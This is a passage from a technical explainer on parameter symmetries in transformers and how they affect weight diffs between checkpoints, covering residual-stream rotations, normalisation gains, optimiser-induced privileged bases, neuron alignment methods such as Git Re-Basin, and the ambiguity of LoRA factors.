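| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain attention | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| With RoPE | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| With 8 groups | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| With both, as in Llama-2-70B | 1,024 | 131,072 |

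Some newer open models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also normalise each head's query and key vectors before applying RoPE. Doubling W_Q then has no effect on the scores, even though it doubles W_QK. So in these models W_QK isn't an invariant, and the scores aren't a function of W_QK alone. Most of the remaining query–key freedom also disappears, because M now has to preserve lengths up to one overall factor and so can't scale planes independently. Scale can still be moved between the learned query and key gains that follow the normalisation, plane by plane. But these gains rule out rotating a plane by anything other than quarter turns, unless its two query gains are equal and so are its two key gains. The remaining freedom in the matrices themselves is one positive scale for W_Q, another for W_K, and the quarter turns.

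### Rotating the residual stream

The changes so far stay inside one head. Rotating the residual stream changes every matrix that touches it.

RMSNorm, the normalisation used in Llama and Qwen2.5, divides the vector h by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Leave the gain out for now and write norm(h) for the first step. Let U be an orthogonal matrix, which means that U^T U = I. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so norm(Uh) = U norm(h). Now change the weights as follows:

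- replace every reader W by W U^T;
- replace every writer W by U W.

The embedding is a writer, so the stream starts as Uh instead of h. Each reader computes W U^T norm(Uh) = W U^T U norm(h) = W norm(h), so the heads and hidden units receive the same inputs as before and produce the same result z. The writer then adds U W z to the stream, which gives Uh + U W z = U(h + W z). This is the old stream rotated by U, so the same argument applies to the next block. At the end, the unembedding undoes the rotation, so the word predictions are the same.

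All layers must use the same U, because each block adds its output to a vector that already contains the outputs of earlier blocks. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) derives this from the skip connections, and *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, makes the same point about the embeddings and the output layer.

*SliceGPT* (2024) states the result as a theorem and uses it to compress models, rotating the stream before deleting rows and columns of the weight matrices. *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to remove extreme activation values that make a model hard to store in 4-bit numbers.

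*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) notes that multiplying the whole stream by a positive number g also leaves the model's output unchanged. Every writer is multiplied by g, and RMSNorm removes the factor before the stream reaches any reader. Stretching some directions more than others isn't a symmetry, because it would change the lengths that RMSNorm divides by.

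Rotating the residual stream by U turns W_QK into U W_QK U^T and W_OV into U W_OV U^T. These products are therefore only covariant under the rotation, although they are invariant under every change of basis inside the head. Their singular values stay the same, while their singular vectors rotate with U.

### What the gain does

In a real model, each normalisation layer has its own gain vector γ, and the next component receives diag(γ) norm(h), where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix with the gains as its diagonal entries. Rotating the residual stream generally turns diag(γ) into a matrix that isn't diagonal, which the layer can't represent because it stores only one number per coordinate. For example, with two coordinates and gains of 1 and 3, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns diag(γ) into the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2).

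One can fold the normalization gain γ into the next matrix. Since W diag(γ) norm(h) = (W diag(γ)) norm(h), replacing each matrix W that reads from the residual stream with W diag(γ) and setting all the gains to 1 leaves the model's function unchanged. One can then rotate the residual stream freely.

If the gains stay in the normalisation layers, the only orthogonal changes of basis left are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip the sign of any of them. Sweeney (2026) proves this in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, assuming that no two coordinates have the same gain in every normalisation layer. Sweeney checked this assumption in five public checkpoints from the Llama-3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Individual layers had ties among as many as 345 coordinates, but no pair was tied in every layer.

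Methods for matching neurons between networks usually search only over reorderings, so the signs are easy to overlook. Sweeney tested the effect of omitting them by applying a known signed reordering to Qwen2.5-1.5B and converting a LoRA adapter for sentiment classification to the new coordinates. The adapter's accuracy was originally 0.945. It was 0.944 when the conversion included the signs and 0.523 when it used only the reordering, which is no better than the model without the adapter.

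Sweeney's result is compatible with the SliceGPT theorem. Sweeney's theorem describes the changes that keep the gains as separate numbers attached to individual coordinates. A checkpoint in which every gain is 1 is also valid for the same architecture, so folding the gains and then rotating the stream gives another ordinary set of weights with the same function. One exception is a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Folding the final gain into the unembedding makes the two matrices different, so the model has to store them separately.

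The gains are partly arbitrary. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can multiply a gain by any non-zero number and divide the matching column of each following reader by the same number. This changes the singular values of the stored readers, W_QK and W_OV, so comparing them between models makes sense only after folding the gains into the readers.

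#### LayerNorm and other designs

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others. Sweeney finds that with the gains in place, the only remaining symmetries are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs at once.

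Rewriting the model restores the rotations here too. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector. Replacing every writer W by C W keeps the mean of the stream at zero, and LayerNorm then does the same thing as RMSNorm. LayerNorm's learned shift goes into the next layer's biases. SliceGPT, Li and Shen, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) all use this conversion. The conversion also shows that adding the same number to every entry in a column of a writer doesn't change the model's output, because this shifts all the coordinates of the stream equally and every later LayerNorm removes the shift.

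A normalisation gain can be folded away only when a weight matrix follows it and can absorb it. QuaRot assumes this arrangement, in which the model normalises each block's input. Gemma 3 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. No weight matrix sits between this second gain and the stream, so the stream can't be rotated freely.

#### How much freedom is there?

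Van Nierop counted the free directions from changes of basis in the heads and rotations of the residual stream together. GPT-2 has about 1.5 million, or 1.3% of its weights, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA has 201 million, or 0.3%. The LLaMA figure ignores RoPE, and correcting for it gives about 118 million. Two equivalent files can look very different even though these shares are small. A rotation of LLaMA's stream has only about 34 million free numbers, but it can change nearly every entry of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

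Nobody has proved that the list of symmetries is complete for the transformer as a whole. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that a large group of changes preserves the function of an entire language model, but they say the group isn't the largest possible. Tran and colleagues (2026) say that no existing work fully describes the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

### Does the stream have a privileged basis?

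If any rotation of the residual stream gives an equally good model, the stream should have no privileged basis. A feature that points in a random direction should then contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, so no coordinate should stand out.

In trained models, some axes of the residual stream are special. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the stream have values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates, they found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which is higher when a set of numbers contains more extreme values. It is 3 for a normal distribution and should be about 3 for the coordinates of a stream with no special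 axes. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations, which shows that the extreme values depended on the axes.

The researchers then tested two explanations.

A model trained without LayerNorm's mean subtraction, and with one gain for all coordinates, had outliers at least as large as those in a model with standard LayerNorm. LayerNorm had seemed a likely cause of the outliers because both the mean subtraction and the gains act on individual coordinates.

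Rounding errors were another possibility, because floating-point numbers lose precision when large and small values mix. But randomly rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss very little. Two other models were trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers that read from and write to it. Both learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3. In the model where all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers remained, but on the axes in which the layers' weights were stored. When every layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared.

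Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers, scales the update to each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves in the direction opposite to (3, 4), while Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, opposite to (1, 1). In rotated axes, the same gradient could be (5, 0). SGD would take the same step as before, but Adam's step would change direction and point directly opposite the gradient. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, applies this to whole training runs. If one rotates the parameter space, trains the network and rotates back, SGD gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

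Elhage and colleagues reached their conclusion by elimination, without training a model with another optimiser, and called it provisional. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also scales each weight's update separately, and about 3 with SGD.

The SGD model also predicted text worst, so it may simply have been too poorly trained to have developed outliers yet. Kaul and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, converts the gradients to randomly rotated axes, applies Adam's scaling there and converts the result back. Combined with a modified softmax, which hadn't removed the outliers on its own, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the models worse. So a transformer can learn as well without outliers, and the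 two experiments together are strong evidence that Adam causes them.

The outlier axes therefore result from how the model was trained, and the function it computes doesn't depend on them. An observation such as "this fine-tune mostly changed coordinate 400 of the stream" can be useful within a family of models that share the same coordinates, and it can even reveal something about training. But rotating both models' residual streams the same way would spread the change over many coordinates without changing the functions the models compute.

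Adam's dependence on axes matters inside attention heads too. Changing M moves the weights without affecting the loss, so the gradient has no component in those directions, and SGD with small steps doesn't drift along them. Morrow trained a small GPT-style model on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps and tracked W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T, which exact gradient descent would keep constant. It stayed constant under SGD but changed under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In another AdamW run, Morrow replaced each head's W_Q and W_K every 200 steps with a balanced pair that had the same W_QK, which had essentially no effect on the loss. So some of AdamW's changes to the query and key matrices can leave the model's function unchanged.

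Hidden units have special axes, whatever the optimiser, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, two ReLU units with inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Bento and Seabra encountered this problem when they tried to rotate activations into axes that suit low-precision storage. On the value–output side of a head, they could build the rotation into the weights without adding computation. In a SwiGLU block, both the activation function and the coordinate-by-coordinate product prevented this, so the model had to perform the rotation every time it ran, which made the block 3 to 5% slower.

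## What happens when two checkpoints are subtracted

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Subtracting one checkpoint from another compares the numbers at each position, which makes sense only if that position has the same role in both models. Rewriting a model with a parameter symmetry changes those roles, so the effect on the diff depends on whether both checkpoints are rewritten or only one.

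### Rewriting both checkpoints the same way

Reordering and rescaling hidden units, changing the basis inside a head and rotating the residual stream all multiply a weight matrix W by fixed matrices, turning it into AWB. Applying the same A and B to both checkpoints gives

A W_ft B − A W_base B = A (W_ft − W_base) B = A ΔW B.

The diff is therefore covariant, meaning it changes by the same rule as the weights. A and B are invertible, so anyone who knows them can recover the original diff.

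For example, suppose fine-tuning changes W_2 from [2, 1] to [2, 1.1] in the earlier ReLU network with two hidden units, where W_1 is the identity matrix. The diff is zero in W_1 and [0, 0.1] in W_2. If we swap the hidden units in both models, fine-tuning changes W_2 from [1, 2] to [1.1, 2], so its diff becomes [0.1, 0]. The diff still describes the same unit's outgoing weight growing by 0.1, but that unit now comes first.

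Both models need the same A and B, which isn't guaranteed when a procedure calculates them from each model's own weights. Folding the normalisation gains into the next matrix is one such procedure. If fine-tuning changed the gains from γ to γ + Δγ, the diff between the folded matrices is

ΔW diag(γ + Δγ) + W_base diag(Δγ).

The extra term is useful in this case because it is the change that fine-tuning itself made to the gains, which a diff of the unfolded matrices would miss.

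#### Which summaries survive

People usually summarize a diff with a few numbers. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the length of the diff written as one long vector. The cosine between two diffs is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. It is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and grows as the others get closer to the largest. The table shows what happens to these summaries when both models undergo the same change.

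| Summary of the diff | Reordering | Rotation | Rescaling | Any invertible change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual entries | move | change | change by known factors | change |
| Number of zero entries | same | changes | same | changes |
| Frobenius norm | same | same | changes | changes |
| Cosine between two diffs | same | same | changes | changes |
| Singular values | same | same | change | change |
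| Top singular vectors | reorder with the coordinates | rotate with the coordinates | change | change |
| Stable rank | same | same | changes | changes |
| Exact rank | same | same | same | same |

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* arranges the symmetries in a similar hierarchy, from reorderings of GELU units up to arbitrary invertible transformations inside a plain attention head.

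A rotation keeps every length and angle, which is why the norm, the cosine and the singular values survive it. Rescaling stretches some coordinates more than others. Any invertible matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (this is just its SVD), so a summary that survives both rotation and rescaling survives everything. Only the exact rank does, and it is rarely informative. As Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out, real diffs have full rank in the strict sense. (Low-rank adapters are an obvious exception.)

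An entry in the diff can also be zero because of rounding. Released models usually store weights in bf16, which keeps only 8 significant bits, so a small enough change is lost. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. A sparse diff may therefore reflect the number format rather than the fine-tune.

SVD doesn't remove the arbitrariness of a diff's entries when the architecture allows rescaling. For example, an MLP block with two ReLU units and two outputs might have an outgoing-matrix diff of ΔW_2 = diag(3, 1), whose top singular direction belongs to unit 1. Multiplying unit 2's outgoing weights by 10 and dividing its incoming weights by 10, in both models, changes neither model's function. But ΔW_2 becomes diag(3, 10), and the top direction now belongs to unit 2. The stable rank only changes from 1.11 to 1.09, so it doesn't reveal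 the switch.

The singular values of the weights themselves have the same weakness. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) looked for ways to detect whether one network descends from another, using 52 pairs of small residual networks, 30 of them related. Comparing singular values perfectly separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones. Reordering hidden units to disguise the networks did not change this, but rescaling the units by random factors between 0.5 and 2 completely reversed the ranking, so that the unrelated pairs looked closer than the related ones.

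### Rewriting only one checkpoint

Now reorder the hidden units of the fine-tuned model alone. The diff of the first-layer weights becomes

P W_ft − W_base = P (W_base + ΔW) − W_base = P ΔW + (P − I) W_base.

P ΔW is the real diff in a new order. (P − I) W_base has nothing to do with fine-tuning, since it is the difference between the base model and a reordered copy of itself. In the two-unit network, it swamps the real diff:

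| Fine-tuned model | Diff of W_1 (rows) | Diff of W_2 | Norm of the whole diff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units in the original order | (0, 0), (0, 0) | [0, 0.1] | 0.1 |
| Units swapped | (−1, 1), (1, −1) | [−0.9, 1] | √5.81 ≈ 2.41 |

The norm is 24 times larger after the swap. Someone who took this diff literally would conclude that fine-tuning had changed both units' incoming weights, although it changed neither.

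The effect is as severe in large models. Each row of (P − I) W_base is the difference between two units' incoming weight vectors. If those vectors are about equally long and roughly at right angles, shuffling all the units gives this term a norm about √2 times that of W_base. In the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured, the diff was between 1.2% and 12.7% of the size of the weights. A full shuffle would therefore add a term 11 to 118 times as large as the diff.

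Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in the instruction-tuned versions of four public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This lowered the cosine with the base model's weights by between 0.934 (for Mistral) and 0.993 (for LLaMA-2). A cosine can't exceed 1, so the shuffled LLaMA-2 chat model had a cosine of at most 0.007 with its base. By this measure, it looked less related to LLaMA-2 than OpenLLaMA did, which has the same architecture but was trained independently and had a cosine of 0.089 with LLaMA-2.

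*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports similar tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Reordering the model's hidden dimension disrupted direct parameter comparison the most, which is consistent with nearly every matrix reading from or writing to the residual stream. In *SELF* (2025), a global reordering substantially changed the query and key weights but barely changed a fingerprint built from singular values and eigenvalues, consistent with the table above.

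### A convincing diff from the wrong base

Accidentally subtracting the wrong checkpoint has a similar effect, and the usual measures of a diff's shape don't reveal it. Altaf came across an example while studying the rank of diffs.

Researchers use rank to judge whether a fine-tune made a narrow or diffuse change. The exact rank is nearly always full, so they use softer measures of rank. Altaf calculated five of these for the diff from instruction-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, for the model's original weights, and for noise (the difference between two random initialisations). Each value is a fraction of the largest possible rank.

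| Measure | Definition | Diff | Original weights | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold count | singular values at least 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.996 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.928 |
| Energy rank | directions needed for 90% of the squared norm | 0.541 | 0.590 | 0.716 |
| Participation ratio | 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the squared norm | 0.381 | 0.537 | 0.754 |
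| Stable rank | squared norm divided by the largest squared singular value | 0.097 | 0.178 | 0.436 |

The diff is almost as spread out as noise by the threshold count, but 4.5 times more concentrated by stable rank. Both results are correct because the diff has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction has 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% in noise. A figure such as "97% of full rank" means little without the value for noise.

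The concentration doesn't identify what the model learned, either. Training the same model on Wikipedia gave a stable rank of 0.093, and training it on Python code gave 0.094. Training on Wikipedia articles with their words scrambled gave the most concentrated diff, at 0.042. Altaf also trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The stable rank was 0.053 with the real preferences and 0.055 when a random half of the pairs were reversed, which left no overall preference to learn.

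The example of a wrong base comes from OLMo 2 1B, whose developers have released checkpoints from each stage of its training. The instruction-tuned model's real parent is the final checkpoint of a mid-training run, which is available only on a separate branch. The cosine between their weights is 0.995. The main release of the base model is the obvious choice of base, but its cosine with the tuned model is 0.00, and Altaf concluded that the two don't share an initialisation. Subtracting this wrong base still gives a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the real diff's 0.080 and far below the 0.336 of noise.

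This happens because trained weights are already more concentrated than noise, and the difference between two unrelated trained matrices can be too. Rank measures also ignore the size of a diff, which would have looked suspicious here. Two perpendicular weight vectors of similar length differ by about 1.4 times that length, while the real diff was only 9.8% of the size of the weights. But size isn't a reliable test, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialist that went through much more training, has a genuine diff larger than its base model's weights.

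Altaf recommends computing the cosine between the two checkpoints before measuring anything else. A cosine near zero shows that the raw subtraction is meaningless but doesn't show why, since both an unrelated model and a reordered copy can produce that result. Computing the cosine separately for each matrix helps. If someone has reordered only the MLP units, the attention matrices will still have cosines near 1.

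Even with the right base, a diff's singular values don't determine its effect. Altaf took the diff between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B, replaced its directions with random ones while keeping its singular values, and added the result to the base model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model scores 59.5% and the instruction-tuned model 64.5%, but the altered model scored only 5.8%. Rotating a diff preserves its singular values, but the model keeps its behaviour only if the base is rotated too.

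### Equivalent fine-tunes with different diffs

A diff can be ambiguous even when nobody has deliberately rewritten the weights. In an attention head so small that W_Q and W_K are single numbers, w_Q and w_K, these weights affect the scores only through their product. If the base model has (w_Q, w_K) = (1, 1), fine-tuning it to (1.2, 1) or to (1, 1.2) gives the same product, 1.2, and so the same function. But the diffs are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and their cosine similarity is 0, as one would expect for two unrelated changes.

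The training method determines which diff appears. Fine-tuning has to end at (1.2, 1) if the keys are frozen and at (1, 1.2) if the queries are frozen. Gradient descent with small steps on both weights would end at about (1.095, 1.095), because the two weights have equal gradients throughout training.

Unlike a reordering, the rescaling that connects these equivalent pairs can be arbitrarily small. Multiplying all of a head's queries by 1.01 and dividing its keys by 1.01 leaves every attention score unchanged but adds about 1% of W_Q to the diff. The entire instruction-tuning diff for Qwen2.5-1.5B is 1.2% of the size of the weights, so the rescaling adds nearly as much as the tuning did. A high cosine similarity between the base and tuned models therefore doesn't rule out this ambiguity.

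### Why raw diffs are usually comparable

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely causes the more drastic problems because it moves the base model's weights only a short way. To swap two hidden units, training would have to move each unit's weights all the way to the other's, and a diff of a few percent is too small for that to happen throughout a layer. The fine-tuned model therefore keeps the base model's order of units and heads and its axes for the residual stream.

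Measurements support this. Altaf found cosines of at least 0.99 between base and tuned weights in all seven base/instruct pairs and between the successive stages of OLMo 2 1B, though a cosine of 0.99 still allows a diff about 14% the size of the weights. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) subtracted Llama-3.1-8B from three of its fine-tunes and found that the differences formed a narrow bell shape around zero. Subtracting it from three Mistral models, which have almost the same architecture but a different origin, gave much larger and less structured differences. They used this pattern to build a storage system that stores fine-tunes as bit-level differences from their base and keeps only one copy of identical matrices. It halved the space that 1,742 randomly chosen language models needed.

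Diffs from one base model can therefore be compared entry by entry. One monitoring method that depends on this trains two small fine-tunes of the same base, one towards a trait such as sycophancy and one towards its opposite, and subtracts their weights to get a direction for the trait. It then computes the cosine between that direction and the diff of another fine-tune. The cosine is meaningful only because the models share the base's coordinates.

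Altaf's signed cosines between diffs indicate roughly what values to expect. Where the table compares two runs on the same kind of data, the second run used a different random seed and a different sample.

| Training data of the two fine-tunes | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and instructions | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 0.080 | 0.329 |
| Code and code | 0.083 | 0.337 |
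| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Instructions and code | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.004 | 0.003 |

A cosine of 0.08 is far above chance. Two random 896 by 896 matrices, a common shape in Qwen2.5-0.5B, typically have a cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative.

The sign of the cosine also contains information that other comparisons discard. Altaf measured how far the 16 strongest output directions of two diffs overlap, which gives the same result for a diff and its negative. This overlap was 0.28 between two DPO runs with real preferences and 0.27 between a real run and a run with half its preferences swapped, so it didn't distinguish the two pairs. The cosines for the same two pairs were 0.084 and 0.040, and the cosine between the other real run and the swapped one was 0.001. These cosines don't cleanly measure the effect of the preferences, because some of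 the runs shared training pairs and there was only one swapped run.

When two fine-tunes share coordinates, a clearly positive cosine between their weight diffs is evidence that they changed the weights in similar ways. A low cosine is much weaker evidence that they learned different things, because a change to the queries and an equivalent change to the keys can have a cosine of 0.

Longer training makes it harder to tell how much of a diff is drift in the coordinates. The code and mathematics specialists in Altaf's study had cosines of only 0.20–0.60 with their base models. Drift could account for some of that difference, but not necessarily most of it. Thakur and Khoury compared models with a score based on the product W_2 W_1, which doesn't depend on the order or scale of the hidden units. LLaMA-2's chat version scored 0.995 against its base, while Code Llama, which had extensive further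 training on code, scored 0.336, a drop that reordering and rescaling can't explain.

### Aligning two networks before subtracting

When two checkpoints use different coordinates, one can search for the symmetry that brings them closest together, apply it to one of them and then subtract. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) pairs hidden units in one checkpoint with units in the other that have similar weights. In a network with one hidden layer, a pair's score is the dot product of the two units' incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. The aim is to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This pairing also minimizes the norm of the diff.

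Here are the scores for the two-unit network after someone has swapped the tuned model's units:

| | Tuned unit 1: in (0, 1), out 1.1 | Tuned unit 2: in (1, 0), out 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base unit 1: in (1, 0), out 2 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Base unit 2: in (0, 1), out 1 | 2.1 | 2 |

Keeping the current order gives a score of 2.2 + 2 = 4.2, and swapping the units gives 5 + 2.1 = 7.1. Swapping the units back and then subtracting gives the original diff, which has norm 0.1.

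With n units there are n! possible pairings. Finding the best one is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves without trying them all, in time that grows roughly with n³. Giving each unit its best match wouldn't work, since two units can have the same best match.

In a network with several hidden layers, reordering one layer also reorders the columns of the next layer's matrix, so the choices interact. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard and that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a score within a fixed factor of the best. Their method solves the assignment for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats this across layers until nothing changes. This usually takes between seconds and a few minutes, but it can miss the best solution. They also describe a version that matches each layer's units separately,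 using their activations on a dataset.

Matching hidden units is easier in transformers if the two models share the same residual-stream coordinates. Each MLP block's hidden units are then internal to the block, so solving one assignment problem per block finds the best ordering exactly.

Attention heads need two steps. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran and colleagues pair up the heads by comparing W_QK and W_OV, again as an assignment problem. For each pair, they then look for the invertible matrix M that minimises

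‖W_Q − M W_Q′‖² + ‖W_K − M^{-T} W_K′‖²,

where W_Q′ and W_K′ come from the model they are converting. They treat values and outputs the same way. The search starts from the best rotation and refines it by gradient descent. With RoPE, the query–key problem splits into a small separate problem for each plane. For the residual stream, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* uses one rotation for the whole model, which an SVD gives directly.

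Alignment also resolves the ambiguity between queries and keys. Of all the pairs (w_Q, w_K) with product 1.2, the closest to the base's (1, 1) is about (1.095, 1.095). Converting either (1.2, 1) or (1, 1.2) to that pair and then subtracting the base gives the same diff, about (0.095, 0.095). This diff still depends on the base model's coordinates, but no longer on which equivalent version of the tuned model one has.

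#### When matching works

Matching works best when one network is derived from the other, because a nearly exact match then exists. Thakur and Khoury tested a version of Git Re-Basin that also corrects for scale. On their small residual networks, it perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs in every test, even after reordering, rescaling and five further epochs of fine-tuning.

Separately trained networks are harder to align, since there may be no symmetry that turns one into something close to the other. Researchers often judge an alignment by the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the two networks' own losses along the straight line between their weights. For two small GPT-2 models trained from scratch, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* reports a barrier of 4.35 without alignment and 1.57 after matching weights. Optimising the alignment on training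 data lowered it to 0.41. Most of that improvement came from adjusting the rotation of the residual stream, while the orderings of heads and units hardly changed.

Tran and colleagues removed the barrier in many models where they had retrained only some of the layers. The barrier remained when they retrained whole models on ImageNet or large text datasets, whichever order of heads they tried. They point out that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one. A remaining barrier may mean no good alignment exists, or only that the search missed it.

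In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a diff from one base model still works on another. They used two versions of the image model CLIP that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. They fine-tuned the older version on a task, then added the diff to the newer version, either unchanged or after reordering it to match the newer version.

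| Task | Newer version alone | With the raw diff | With the aligned diff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.0% | −7.6 points | +5.0 points |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.5% | −0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.4% | −5.4 points | +1.1 points |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0% | −22.0 points | +3.6 points |

Alignment turned a harmful diff into a slightly helpful one. But the fine-tuned older version scored above 95% on every task except textures, so most of the diff's effect didn't transfer. The method uses only reorderings, and it pairs heads by the singular values of their query, key and value matrices. Reordering and rotation leave these values unchanged, but the other changes of basis that a head allows can alter them, so the method may have left some of the mismatch uncorrected.

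Better matching might not be enough. In *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, Chijiwa (2023) asked whether a reordering π could turn one network's training updates into another's, so that π(θ_1^t − θ_1^{t−1}) ≈ θ_2^t − θ_2^{t−1} at each step t. For ReLU networks with one very wide hidden layer, Chijiwa proved that some reordering makes the two networks' average gradients nearly equal at initialisation. The correspondence was weak in modern architectures, and it could break down after a few hundred training steps.

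## Low-rank adapters: one update, many factor pairs

A LoRA adapter file already contains the weight diff in factored form, so no subtraction is needed. The adapter adds BA to the frozen base weights, where B has r columns and A has r rows. Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed number, often α/r. The formulas below treat that number as part of B, but anyone comparing adapters with different settings has to include it. Because the base weights are frozen, adapters for the same base model share its coordinates, but the factors also have their own coordinates in the r-dimensional space between A and B, and these are arbitrary.

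Take any invertible r-by-r matrix G, and replace B by BG and A by G^{-1}A. The product is

(BG)(G^{-1}A) = B(GG^{-1})A = BA,

so the new pair makes the same update. An attention head's value and output matrices have the same freedom. G has r² entries, which leaves r² free numbers for each adapted matrix, or 256 at rank 16. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 numbers. The free ones are only 0.2% of that total, but changing G can change all 131,072.

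*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that there is no further freedom when BA has rank r. For any two factor pairs with the same product, exactly one invertible G turns the first into the second. If B̃Ã = BA, the columns of B and the columns of B̃ are both bases of the column space of BA, so B̃ = BG for exactly one invertible G. Then BGÃ = BA, and since the columns of B are independent, GÃ = A. If BA has rank below r, there is more freedom, as there is for an attention head with a row of zeros in W_V.

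At rank 1, B is a single column b, A is a single row a^T, and G is a non-zero number c. The equivalent pairs are cb and a^T/c, so only a scale and a sign are free, and one can read both directions from the file. The adapter takes the dot product of the input with a and adds that multiple of b to the output. From rank 2 upwards, G can also mix the columns of B, so the update no longer determines the directions of the individual columns in the file.

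### The importance of a component

A rank-r adapter looks like r rank-one adapters added together, since

BA = b_1a_1^T + b_2a_2^T + … + b_ra_r^T,

where b_i is column i of B and a_i^T is row i of A. But these components depend on G. Let B be the 2-by-2 identity matrix and A = diag(3, 1), and let G have rows (1, t) and (0, 1). Then BG equals G, and G^{-1}A has rows (3, −t) and (0, 1).

| t | Component 1 (rows) | Component 2 (rows) | Their norms |
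| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (3, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 3 and 1 |
| 4 | (3, −4), (0, 0) | (0, 4), (0, 1) | 5 and 4.1 |
| 100 | (3, −100), (0, 0) | (0, 100), (0, 1) | 100.04 and 100.00 |

In every row of the table, the two components add up to diag(3, 1), whose norm is about 3.2. Deleting component 1 changes ΔW by a matrix of norm √(9 + t²), so the component's apparent importance has no upper limit. When t is large, both components are huge and nearly cancel.

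Kim proves that this happens in every adapter of rank 2 or more. As G varies, the size of the change from deleting a given component takes every value from the smallest non-zero singular value of BA upwards. It cannot be smaller because deleting a component leaves a matrix of rank at most r − 1, and by a property of the SVD, every such matrix is at least that far from BA. In the example, this minimum is 1, and deleting component 1 gives it if we start from t = 0 and swap the two indices. Kim also proves that the set of components changes unless G only reorders the indices and rescales each one.

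Rescaling alone can mislead someone who ranks the indices to decide which to prune. One way to rank them is by the size of the loss gradient for each index's column of B and row of A. If we multiply the column by c and divide the row by c, the component doesn't change, but the column's gradient shrinks by a factor of c and the row's grows by the same factor.

Kim tested this on six trained adapters in a study mostly about attention heads. Three were rank-16 adapters for DistilBERT, trained to classify sentiment, and three were rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa, trained to recognise paraphrases. Rescaling their indices changed no predictions. The table compares the gradient rankings before and after rescaling, as medians over each group of three. It shows the overlaps as counts, which Kim reported as fractions.

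| | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indices in one adapter, over all its matrices | 384 | 288 |
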